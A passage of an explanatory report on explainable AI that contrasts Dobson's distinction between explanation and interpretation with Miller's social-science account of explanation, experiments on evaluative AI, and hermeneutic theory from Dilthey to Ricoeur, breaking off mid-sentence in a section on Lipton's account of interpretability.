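# Explanation and Interpretation of Black-Box Machine-Learning Models: Why a Confidence Score Does Not Make a Model Interpretable

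## The claim and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of computer science that develops ways to show people how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, yet people encounter their results in everyday life. For example, a loan applicant rejected by an automated credit-scoring system may want to know why, whether the decision was fair and what would change it (Zhong, 2026, *GFGE*). Software can attach a percentage to such an output or rank the inputs that most influenced it. Researchers disagree about how much understanding either provides.

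The literary scholar James Dobson writes in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks* (2023) that a model may display 80% confidence that an image shows a dog, for example, but "this does not mean that the model or its outputs are interpretable." His reason is that explanation and interpretation are different tasks. Explanation describes how something works or how a model made a decision, while interpretation sets out what meaning there might be in "ambiguities discovered during the operation of the model."

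Dobson illustrates that last phrase with an example. Suppose a researcher gives a language model a sum to complete and sorts the candidate answers by probability. The candidates are numbers, which suggests that the model may have learned something about addition. But the probabilities don't explain why the other numbers appear on the list, so what the model has learned remains ambiguous, and Dobson suspects that it may not be entirely about addition.

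### From photographs to a percentage

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several categories. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write any model as $f_\theta(x)$, a fixed function *f* that turns an input *x* into a prediction, given a set of parameters θ. For a picture of a dog, *x* is the grid of pixel values. The parameters of a neural network are mostly its weights, numbers that control how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next.

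Training sets a network's weights, in a process described by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). Engineers first collect a large set of pictures and label each with its category. The network receives a picture and produces a score for each category. At the start, the right category is unlikely to have the highest score. A formula measures the gap between these scores and the ones the engineers want, the program adjusts the weights a little to shrink the gap, and the cycle repeats. A large network may have hundreds of millions of weights.

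TensorFlow's *Image classification*, a tutorial for a popular programming library, goes through the same steps on a small scale, with 3,670 photographs of flowers in five categories. The program resizes each photograph to 180 by 180 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives the model 97,200 numbers per photograph. It trains on 80% of the photographs and holds back the rest for checking. Even this small network has almost four million weights, none of them set by hand. Given a new picture, the program prints the most likely category and a "percent confidence" to two decimal places. Those decimals don't show that the model is good, because the same line of code would have printed them for the tutorial's first version, which got only around 60% of the held-back photographs right.

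The percentage is a confidence score: the probability that a model attaches to its own output. A larger classifier called ResNet, whose versions have between 18 and 152 layers, gives a fuller picture of what such scores look like. PyTorch, another programming library, distributes the network with instructions for printing its scores over the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a big collection of labelled images, after a function named softmax has turned the scores into probabilities. CMKL University's *Deep Residual Network (ResNet)*, a teaching page adapted from those instructions, shows the five highest for a photograph of a dog:

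| Category | Confidence score |
|---|---|
| Samoyed | 88.5% |
| Arctic fox | 4.6% |
| White wolf | 4.4% |
| Pomeranian | 0.6% |
| Great Pyrenees | 0.5% |

The other 995 categories share the remaining 1.5%.

A feature attribution gives each feature a number that is meant to measure how much that feature contributed to one particular output. A feature is a property of the input that a model uses, such as a word count or the brightness of a patch of pixels. Software usually displays the numbers as colours or bars. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces several of these displays. One colours the pixels in a photograph that count towards "dog" or towards "cat". Another starts from the model's baseline value and adds the contribution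 of each feature until it reaches the final prediction. A third highlights the snow behind a husky that a classifier had labelled as a wolf.

### Two sources of opacity

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow its route from input to output. Dobson distinguishes two reasons for this, one of which is complexity. He writes mainly about Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. In 2023 they commonly had twelve to ninety-six layers. The basic version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a fairly small Transformer, has 144 attention heads, which are components that relate the words of a text to one another. Even with full access to these heads, researchers found it unclear what each contributes.

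The other reason is that people lack access. Some models need hardware that most scholars do not have, and some companies treat their models as trade secrets. Dobson adds, as a suspicion rather than a finding, that a company might prefer a more complicated design because it hides more. Makers can also call a model open while keeping its training data private.

Secrecy and complexity can each make a model opaque without the other. Anyone can download the network that produced the Samoyed score and print every weight in it, but the printout would not show why "Samoyed" scored higher than "Arctic fox". A bank's secret five-question scorecard would be simple to follow for anyone allowed to see it, but opaque to the applicant. A court can order a company to disclose a model, but disclosure would not make a model with ninety-six layers easy to follow.

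### Three questions about one dog

Someone who sees the label "Samoyed" on the photograph might ask how sure the model is. Of the two displays, only the confidence score shows this. How accurately it does so depends on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence.

Someone else might ask why the label is "Samoyed" and not "Arctic fox". The list of scores can't answer this, because two networks could print the same list for this photograph, with 88.5% for "Samoyed", even if one responds to the shape of the muzzle and the other to pale fur. To answer, one would need to know which features counted for the dog and against the fox, and that would be an explanation in Dobson's sense. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, treats why-questions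 as having the form "why this rather than that?"

An account of what the label, or the pattern behind it, could mean is an interpretation in Dobson's sense. Suppose a feature attribution shows that pale pixels around the animal's head drove the score. The pattern the network learned might then correspond to the breed, to white fur on any animal, or to the kind of photograph people take of such dogs. The runners-up, an Arctic fox and a white wolf, fit more than one of these readings. The label raises a similar difficulty. "Samoyed" is one of 1,000 categories that people chose, and the choice was open to dispute. Dobson notes that ImageNet's makers revised their categories and removed many images after critics examined them.

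*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), an essay that draws on Wittgenstein's philosophy of language, similarly divides the problem of interpretability into three: the weight of the input information, the functioning of the system, and its application. It makes sense that confidence is not on the list, since a reader can know a model's exact confidence score without understanding any of the three better.

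Dobson's sentence contains two claims, one stronger than the other. The narrow claim is that a confidence score does not make a model interpretable. This is easy to accept, perhaps too easy, because by Dobson's own definition a score alone is hardly an explanation either, since 88.5% does not show how the network reached "Samoyed". Dobson concedes something close to this later in the essay, where summary measures of accuracy count only as "low-level explanations" that leave out the features a prediction was based on.

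The broad claim is that even a good explanation would leave interpretation undone. *Interpretable Outputs* (2021), an earlier essay by Dobson, argues for this directly, on the grounds that an explanation can succeed without resolving the uncertainty and ambiguity in the data, while an interpretation often starts from them. A sceptic could reply that the ambiguity is only a gap in the explanation. If researchers knew every feature the network responds to, and how strongly, they would know whether it had learned the breed or the fur, and no question about meaning would remain. Dobson would presumably answer that somebody still has to decide what to call the pattern, and whether the category was sensible to begin with. Whether the broad claim is true depends on this disagreement, while the narrow claim can be true whichever side is right.

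### A word with incompatible definitions

"Interpretability" has no settled meaning, which makes the argument harder to follow. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, uses "explainability" for the mechanisms of a system and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" in nearly the opposite sense, for mechanism, and "explainability" for the connection between a model and what scientists already know. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a person, or to present it "in understandable terms". A well-explained model is then already interpretable, so this definition alone makes Dobson's broad claim false. Even Miller, whose survey Dobson cites for the contrast between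 the two terms, equates interpretability with explainability.

Practitioners disagree too. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 7 of the 15 people it asked from industry and academia thought the two terms interchangeable, while the others drew a clear line between them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. To avoid this, their specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), uses "explainability" as the umbrella term.

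This report uses "explanation" to mean an account of how or why a model reached an output, and "interpretation" to mean an account of the possible meanings of what is ambiguous in a model's operation or output. Where a source uses either word differently, the report gives the source's meaning beside it. "Interpretability" always appears with the name of the author whose definition is being discussed. These definitions are close to Dobson's, but using them does not mean accepting the broad claim. Under them, a complete explanation could still leave nothing to interpret.

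### What could count for or against the claim

Conceptual argument can show whether explanation and interpretation are separate tasks or two names for the same task, but not that the difference matters to anyone who uses a model.

Mathematics applies mainly to the narrow claim. If classifiers can reach the same score through different computations, studying the score alone cannot show which computation produced it, and a proof of this would hold for every model of the kind it covers. Mathematics can also establish what a feature attribution guarantees about the model it describes, but a proof about the numbers does not establish what "Samoyed" means.

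To study meaning, researchers have to look inside particular models. In a case study, they open a classifier, find the features behind its outputs and ask what these could stand for. One good case is enough to show that a high score can hide an ambiguity, but not how often this happens. Laboratory experiments allow more control, because researchers can alter an internal pattern and watch whether the output changes. If the same pattern responds to several unrelated things, then access to the whole network does not by itself fix a meaning, which supports Dobson's broad claim. If routine measurement could tie every pattern to one meaning, interpretation would start to look like more explanation, as the sceptic expects.

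Zhong calls the recipient's understanding "an empirical question" that making model information visible does not settle. Experimenters can show some people a score and others an explanation, then measure reliance, meaning how far each group follows the model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. If a bare score served people as well as anything else, the distinction would lose much of its practical importance. That would not show that the score had made the model interpretable in Dobson's sense, because people can use a number well without understanding where it came from.

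Court rulings on automated decisions are another kind of evidence. Dobson follows the scholar David Berry, who holds that a humanist sense of understanding should inform efforts to understand such decisions. Judges have to decide whether the person affected received an adequate account, and sometimes what a company must disclose. Their rulings can show whether the law requires a score, the reasons behind it, or something closer to its meaning. The rulings are weak evidence about how the models work, because a court can accept an account that satisfies the law but misdescribes the computation.

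## Miller's account of explanation, drawn from the social sciences

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the survey that Dobson cites, appeared online in 2017 and in a journal in 2019. Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and discussed a selection of them. He thought AI researchers needed this work because most of them relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation, and people who know a model thoroughly are poor judges of what helps a lay user. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the same gap and reports that Miller and colleagues had earlier checked a curated reading list on explainable AI and found that none of its papers used social-science work on explanation.

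The survey is mostly about how people explain things to each other. Miller infers the implications for software from that research, and almost none of the experiments below involved a machine-learning model.

### What counts as an explanation

Miller uses the word "explanation" for two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, someone works out what caused an event and selects some of the causes. The product is the resulting answer. In the social process, the explainer passes that answer on, usually in an exchange, until the other person knows enough to understand the causes. By this standard, displaying every cause of a software output does not necessarily explain it, because a lay user may not understand the display.

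Explanations can answer several kinds of question, which Miller arranges on a ladder adapted from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's work on causation. What-questions, such as "what happened?", are at the bottom. People can answer them by association, inferring what probably accompanied the things they observed. How-questions are harder because people have to find the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. Why-questions are at the top. To answer one, a person has to imagine that something that happened had not, and work out what would have followed.

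There is some evidence that people do this. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants two balls colliding near a gate and tracked their eyes while they judged what would have happened without the collision. Their gaze followed the path the ball would have taken. Because the task asked them to imagine this, the result is better evidence that people can reason this way than that they always do.

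### A spider rather than a beetle

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A deliberately simple table gives the features of four types, including these:

| Feature | Spider | Beetle | Bee | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Eyes | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Wings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A user asks why the program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but the program can leave these out because one difference is enough to answer the question.

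If the question is only "Why is it a spider?", with no alternative named, a full answer would have to cite every cause of the label. Eight legs alone wouldn't be enough, since octopuses have eight legs too, as the user points out later in the dialogue. Miller takes this argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton, along with the terms "fact" for what happened (the label "spider") and "foil" for what did not happen (the label "beetle"). A good answer to a contrastive question cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

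The right answer therefore depends on the foil. If the user asks why an image shows a fly and not a beetle, the number of legs doesn't explain it, since both have six. The number of eyes does, since flies have five and beetles have two.

People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well. Listeners can usually guess the foil from the wording or tone of voice, but a program may need the user to specify it.

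Among the experiments Miller cites for this finding, one by Chin-Parker and Cantelon comes closest to a classifier's task. They showed people robots from different categories, then asked some to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The describers mentioned significantly more features overall, while the explainers picked out the ones that distinguished the categories.

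The result supports a preference for contrastive features, but Miller goes further and writes that people ask only for contrastive explanations. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he also cites, disagree. The robot experiment does not rule out their view, which is that people sometimes ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and that a proper answer then has to trace an unbroken chain of causes.

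### How people choose among causes

Even a short story can contain more causes than people want to hear. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read a story, a few paragraphs long, in which a Mr Jones died when a truck hit his car. The psychologist Denis Hilton later counted over 20 events and 30 causes in it. One group read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and another that he had taken his normal route but left early. The participants then imagined being his family and finished a sentence beginning "if only". Most of the first group wished he had taken a different route, while the second group more often wished he had not left early. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to take the side of the truck driver's family instead, they more often wished the driver had acted differently.

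People favour unusual causes, and which cause they choose depends on whose side they take. They also favour deliberate acts. Girotto and colleagues wrote a story in which a Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious. Four events had delayed him, including heavy traffic and his decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

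Miller describes this selection as biased, and an experiment by Samland and Waldmann illustrates this. In their story, only administrative assistants may take pens from a cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, and then there are none left. The two acts contributed equally to the shortage, but participants gave the professor's act a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's. In Hilton's interpretation, they took "cause" to mean something like "responsible". If so, an explanation that people find natural may contain a judgement about blame that is not part of the events.

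People also adapt their explanations to the listener. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Some participants believed that this person already knew about George's character, and others that the person knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants supplied the information they thought the listener was missing. This is one of the results behind Miller's finding that explanations are social, meaning that people treat them as part of a conversation, in which a speaker should say what is relevant and no more than the listener needs.

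Irrelevant details can make an explanation worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant details about David, the predictions became less extreme in both cases, as if people were giving less weight to the hours. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told participants that the details had been picked at random from David's history, and the effect disappeared. Apparently, people had assumed that any detail they were given was relevant. Miller infers that a program that lists every cause of an output may lead people to give less weight to the important ones.

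### Probability, and what "80% spider" answers

Miller's remaining finding is that citing a probability or a statistical relationship is less effective than citing a cause, and that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with the cause of the generalisation. The heading, "Probabilities probably don't matter", is broader than the finding and easy to misquote. Below it, Miller writes that truth and likelihood are important in explanation and that "probabilities really do matter".

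Two examples illustrate this. In the first, someone draws a ball from a bag of red balls and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, and "because someone painted it" is a better one. In the second, a student asks a teacher why an exam earned only 50%. Hearing that most students got around 50% won't satisfy the student. It would help to know why most of them did, and better still to know what was wrong with the student's own exam.

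The experiments Miller cites here instead mostly test whether people prefer the most probable explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman named Cheryl who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred to explain her symptoms by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes, such as a stomach virus for the nausea.

Lombrozo pointed out that they might have thought the pregnancy more likely, since three independent misfortunes rarely coincide. She ran a similar experiment and told some participants how common each disease was, choosing figures that made the combination more probable than the single cause. They still preferred the single cause, but less strongly, and the preference weakened further when she gave them the probability of the combination directly. The figures therefore influenced their judgments, but less than strict reasoning from probabilities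 would require.

Prasada and Dillingham come closer to Miller's claim. They asked people to judge answers to questions such as "why is this a dog?" Some answers cited features that a thing has because of its kind, such as a bee's stinger. Others cited features that only tend to accompany the kind, such as the dab of paint that beekeepers put on most domesticated queen bees. Participants rated the first sort much higher, which is decent evidence that a bare correlation makes a weak explanation. But none of these studies gave people a confidence score, so applying the finding to scores depends largely on the balls and the exam.

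Suppose that Miller's program had added "80% spider" to its label. In the dialogue, the user asks four things:

- why the label is "spider" instead of "beetle";
- why the program inferred eight legs instead of six;
- how it knows that spiders have eight legs;
- why it did not choose "octopus".

The score doesn't answer any of these questions, because it gives only the program's confidence, which the user never asks about. It belongs at the bottom of Miller's ladder because it measures how strongly the program associates this picture with a category.

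If a program always prints the category with the highest score, the scores explain why it printed a particular label. "Because 'spider' scored 80% and nothing else came close" is a true and even a causal answer to why the word "spider" appeared on the screen. But the scores don't explain why the picture scored 80%. Similarly, having only red balls in the bag explains why a red one came out, but not why that ball is red.

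A number can still be useful in an explanation. When the user asks why the program links eight legs with spiders, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training pictures had the label "spider". This statistical generalisation is a good answer because those pictures caused the program to make the link. The "80%" figure summarises the result and has no such role in producing the evidence for the label.

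### Dobson's two citations of Miller

Dobson has cited the survey for two nearly opposite purposes. *Interpretable Outputs* (2021) cites it for efforts that have "primarily asserted that explanation and interpretation are the same". The 2023 essay cites it beside the statement that explainability and interpretability have different objects and goals.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* equates interpretability with explainability, so reading the 2023 citation as a report of Miller's view gets him wrong. Following Biran and Cotton, Miller defines interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He treats an explanation given after the fact as one way to understand that cause, and building a model whose decisions are easier to understand in the first place as another.

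The 2021 citation is closer to the text, though not exact. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same, but does not address whether explanation is the same as interpretation in Dobson's sense, a sense mostly absent from the survey. Miller does report Malle's view that people ask for explanations partly "to find meaning", but Malle means that they want to reconcile contradictions in what they already know.

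One sentence in Miller's survey gives Dobson some support by noting that some explanations are non-causal, such as explaining "what was meant by a particular remark". Miller puts these out of scope and adds that they raise different challenges for explainable AI. He therefore accepts that some questions about meaning fall outside an account of causes, which is part of what Dobson needs. But he still calls the answers explanations, and he doesn't say that a classifier's outputs raise such questions. The survey is consistent with Dobson's broad claim that a good explanation leaves interpretation undone, but doesn't argue for it.

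### Convincing explanations, and the needs of auditors

A critic could object that an account of what people like in an explanation shows designers how to manipulate them. Miller partly invites this objection by suggesting that a less likely explanation that convinces people may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get them to act in some positive way. Where the aim is trust, he would let designers give simplicity and generality as much weight as likelihood, or even more. A program built on that advice could persuade people with an explanation that isn't faithful, meaning it doesn't match what the model computed.

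In Miller's defence, he treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation in the same survey. He also describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and in how many of the causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the recommender, although they took more effort. Complete but incorrect explanations also improved understanding but reduced trust.

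That is one study of music recommendations, which people can check by listening. I expect people to believe a false explanation for longer when they can't check the result, as with a rejected loan. The example of the pens in the cupboard also suggests that an explainer can mislead people without saying anything false, by mentioning one true cause rather than another.

Another objection is that the kind of explanation Miller studied does not suit experts and auditors. His survey concentrates on "everyday" explanations of particular events, which are short and leave out most causes. Those omissions can defeat the purpose of an audit. Suppose a bank's model marks down everyone from a certain postcode, and two applicants from that postcode get different results. If an auditor asks why the model rejected one rather than the other, a correct contrastive answer might cite income, but it would omit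 the postcode because that counted equally against both. The auditor could compare the rejected applicant with someone from elsewhere, but would have to suspect the postcode first.

Miller can reply that his account already makes explanation depend on the question and on the person asking. In an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues, people preferred whichever type of explanation suited their task, so an auditor may well want a different kind from a customer. This reply seems right, but it implies that the findings about short, selective answers are a poor guide for audits. Someone who has to find every influence on a decision is asking the plain "why?" that Van Bouwel and Weber described, and needs a long answer.

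### Evaluative AI and its tests

Miller (2023) has since proposed a different approach for expert decision-makers. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, he argues that current tools recommend an answer and then defend it. A contrastive explanation of a recommendation gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others. Miller now calls this persuasive, because the user doesn't learn what counts against the recommendation or what supports an alternative.

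Miller illustrates the point with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you the evidence for and against it. He asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, and only three of over 100 people chose Bluster. That is weak evidence about what they would use in practice since, as Miller admits, Prudence makes people do more work.

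Miller calls software that behaves like Prudence "evaluative AI". In his sketch, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor can then look up the evidence on each. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour, while itchiness and an asymmetric shape count against. The tool could highlight the diagnoses whose probabilities are close to the highest, "perhaps withholding the probabilities themselves". Miller worries that a doctor who sees the numbers will fixate on the most probable diagnosis, though elsewhere he lists probabilities among the things a tool might show. He limits the proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions where people have time to think, and says that his four earlier findings still apply.

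This partly resembles interpretation in Dobson's sense, because it keeps several possibilities open and leaves the judgement to a person. But the possibilities concern the patient's skin, whereas Dobson's questions about meaning begin with what the model's "scarring" pattern represents. The tool presents "scarring" as evidence without addressing that question.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system, using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a given feature and hypothesis, the weight is

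$$W = \log \frac{p}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability of finding the feature if the hypothesis is true, and *q* is the probability of finding it if one of the other hypotheses is true instead. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that the arthropod program finds eight legs in 96% of spider pictures and, through miscounting, in 8% of the others. The ratio is 12, and its natural logarithm is about 2.5. If the four types are equally common, the odds of a spider start at 1 to 3. Multiplying by 12 gives 4 to 1, which is 80%. Here the weights show what went into the score. Another picture could also reach 80% with stronger evidence from the legs and some evidence against from the eyes, and only the weights would reveal the difference.

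Le and colleagues tested the system on 302 people, who estimated whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The first group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence on all three prices but no prediction, as evaluative AI proposes. The third group had the best Brier score, a measure that penalises confident mistakes and on which lower is better. It scored 0.267, against 0.290 for the first group and 0.295 for the second, and took no longer than either. The third group agreed with the model less often than the first when the model was wrong (53% against 74%), but also disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% against 18%).

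The model was wrong about half of the houses, which is a hard test for any method that displays the model's predictions. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the gain would shrink. By my calculation from these percentages, showing evidence on every option would lose more correct answers than it gained once the model was wrong less than about a quarter of the time. The evidence can also mislead people. For one house it all pointed to a medium price, and everyone in the evaluative group who had to explain their choice in writing picked "medium", but the true price was high.

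People might catch such errors if they could dispute the evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building these tools on computational argumentation, which represents claims and the arguments for and against them in a form software can process. The paper sets out a research programme and does not report a test.

A newer experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), found no significant difference in accuracy between five groups given different kinds of AI assistance or none. The 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The assistance came from GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had fixed at 70% accuracy. One group had no help, and another could explore evidence without a recommendation. The other three saw a recommendation, either on its own, with an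 explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The people who explored evidence without a recommendation were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

What differed was how much evidence people required before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this with a quantity from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

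$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of present themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of absent themes the person wrongly accepts, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means the person says yes on weaker evidence. Compared with its value for people who had no help, *c* was 0.19 lower for people given only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for people given a recommendation with an explanation. It did not differ significantly for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

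Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and warn that in a criminal investigation it could lead to more false accusations. That concern is fair, but in this experiment the shift brought people closer to balance. When *c* is zero, people miss present themes at the same rate as they accept absent ones. The estimated baseline was 1.16, so people without help were far too reluctant to say yes, and *c* fell by 0.34. Whether this counts as harm depends on which mistake is worse, and in a word puzzle neither matters much. The experiment does show that two tools can produce equal accuracy while changing people's standards of evidence differently, which comparing accuracy alone would have missed.

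Participants who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds shifted just as much. They were still members of the public solving puzzles, whereas Miller designed evaluative AI largely for professionals such as doctors. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study, adopts his framework but cautions that using it takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of how well such tools work for experts doing real tasks.

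## What interpretation means in the humanities and in machine learning

Dobson takes the word "interpretation" from literary studies, where it belongs to hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpreting texts and other meaningful things. Hermeneutics began with the Bible and the classics. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) describes its early aim as recovering what an author intended or securing a fixed meaning. Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834), a German theologian, extended hermeneutics to everything people say or write.

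### Explaining nature and understanding people

A contrast much like Dobson's goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911). Dilthey held that the natural sciences looked for causal laws, while the main task of the human sciences, which for him ranged from literary studies to economics, was to understand what human actions and creations mean. He developed this distinction in his 1894 essay *Ideas Concerning a Descriptive and Analytic Psychology* (translated 1977). People explain through "purely intellectual processes", he wrote, but understand "through the cooperation of all the powers of the mind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, 2008). He also traced the ideal of an explanatory science to atomic physics.

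*The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) uses a castle to illustrate the difference between explanation and interpretation. The materials and building techniques explain how the castle came to stand where it does, but understanding why its builders wanted it in that place at that time requires interpreting historical evidence.

Dilthey did not make the contrast absolute. He thought economists might find causal laws of growth, for example, and doubted only that anyone would find laws of history as a whole. He also changed his mind about how understanding works. In 1894 he held that people understand human life directly, because they live it. By 1900 he had concluded that this direct understanding wasn't reliable and that understanding requires interpreting what people leave behind, such as texts and actions.

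A dog classifier falls partly on each side. Its arithmetic is as impersonal as physics, and nobody wrote the weights to express a meaning. But people took the photographs, chose the categories and attached the labels, and Dilthey wanted scholars to interpret human products of this kind.

### The circle and the interpreter's standpoint

Suppose a reader sees the word "bank" in the first line of a poem and pictures a river. Ten lines later the poem turns out to be about debt, so the reader reinterprets the first line, which may in turn change what the rest seems to mean. Scholars call this movement between part and whole the hermeneutic circle. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, describe it as an iterative process in which each new idea of the whole leads to another look at the parts. Schleiermacher saw the circle as the way understanding progresses and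 did not consider it vicious.

Hans-Georg Gadamer, a twentieth-century German philosopher, put more weight on the reader. Interpreters bring their own assumptions and language, which affect what they notice. Gadamer called the meeting of their background with the work a "fusion of horizons", and held that meaning arises from this meeting rather than being already in the text. In an example from Kommers and colleagues, someone who reads *Huckleberry Finn* today relates to it differently from a nineteenth-century American reader. This doesn't make every reading equally good, and much of hermeneutics is about what entitles a reader to an interpretation.

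The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur thought that Gadamer separated truth and method too sharply. *Paul Ricoeur's Hermeneutic Style* presents his view that explanation and understanding are two parts of one arc, which begins when a reader faces a text. Cătălin Bobb, a researcher at the Romanian Academy, gives Ricoeur's formula as "To explain more is to understand better". A scholar who works out how the rhymes tie the river to the debt explains how the poem is built, and readers may then see a meaning they had missed.

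Ricoeur's view is a problem for anyone who wants to keep explanation and interpretation separate. If he is right, a good explanation improves the interpretation that follows, so a researcher who wants to know what a network's patterns mean has good reason to explain as much as possible first.

### Ambiguity as the material of interpretation

For Dobson, interpretation starts when somebody encounters evidence and finds it uncertain. *Interpretable Outputs* describes the next step with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term "warrant", which means the link between evidence and a claim. Writers often leave the warrant unstated. For example, someone might claim that the network has learned to recognise Samoyeds because the photograph scored 88.5% for "Samoyed". The warrant would be that only a network that has learned to recognise the breed could produce such a high score. Stating this warrant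 makes its weakness obvious, because a network that responds to pale fur could produce the same score.

An explanation that listed the pixels behind the score would leave open whether the score reflects the breed or the fur. An interpretation would argue for one of these readings, or argue that there is too little evidence to choose between them. Readers would judge that argument by its plausibility, which Dobson distinguishes from checking a calculation.

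In the same essay, Dobson warns that high accuracy and confidence scores can serve as rhetoric because they appeal to what readers already believe. But he also lists probability values, along with coefficients and weights, among the outputs that scholars need to see. These positions are consistent if a score is evidence for an interpretation rather than the result of one. As evidence, the 4.6% for "Arctic fox" may be more useful than the 88.5%, since Dobson expects to find the interesting questions in outliers and poor fits.

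Dobson is also a co-author of *Computational Hermeneutics*, which applies these ideas to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other material. Kommers and colleagues argue that such systems face the same difficulties as a literary critic: meaning depends on context, several readings can be valid at once, and readings conflict. They write that the systems "do" interpretation, though not as people do. Their example is the attention mechanism of Transformers, which they call the hermeneutic circle in action. The comparison is partly right, since attention adjusts the numbers for each word based on the other words. But it leaves out a human reader's ability to notice that a reading has failed and say why.

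Their argument supports Dobson's remark about the dog less than one might expect. Kommers and colleagues accept that standard scoring works for well-defined tasks with a single right answer, and their complaint is about poems, conversations and other cultural products. Deciding whether a photograph shows a Samoyed is close to a well-defined task. The answer is hardly ambiguous, so anything to interpret must lie in how the network works or in the choice of categories.

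Researchers who apply hermeneutics to AI disagree about whether machines interpret. Razeghi, a computer scientist, reserves understanding for people who have a place in history and can answer for what they say. In his view, a model's output is only a candidate reading, and what matters is how somebody adopts or rejects it. He worries about users who accept a fluent output as the settled meaning without asking for alternatives or checking the supporting passages.

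Demichelis takes a middle position, arguing that machines interpret but do not understand, because understanding involves a feeling ("Got it!") that they lack. This is a weak test, since people can have the feeling and be wrong. Razeghi cites research on such illusions of understanding among users of language models.

Demichelis also prefers "interpretability" to "explainability" for the tools that estimate how much each variable counted, because they give estimates rather than a clear explanation. In this usage, people interpret when they cannot explain. An exact method would remove Demichelis's reason for using the word, but Dobson, who means something else by interpretation, would still ask what the pattern means.

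### Models that people can follow

Computer scientists mostly came to the word differently. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) begins by asking why anyone wants more than good predictions. The usual measures of a model only compare its predictions with the right answers, so people who still ask for interpretability must want something those measures leave out. In an example from the ACM Queue version (2018), basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, so a classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball. It would do very well on held-out pictures from the same set but mistake a pumpkin for a basketball.

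Lipton found that researchers used the word for two broad things. One is transparency, or some grasp of how the model works, which he divides into three levels:

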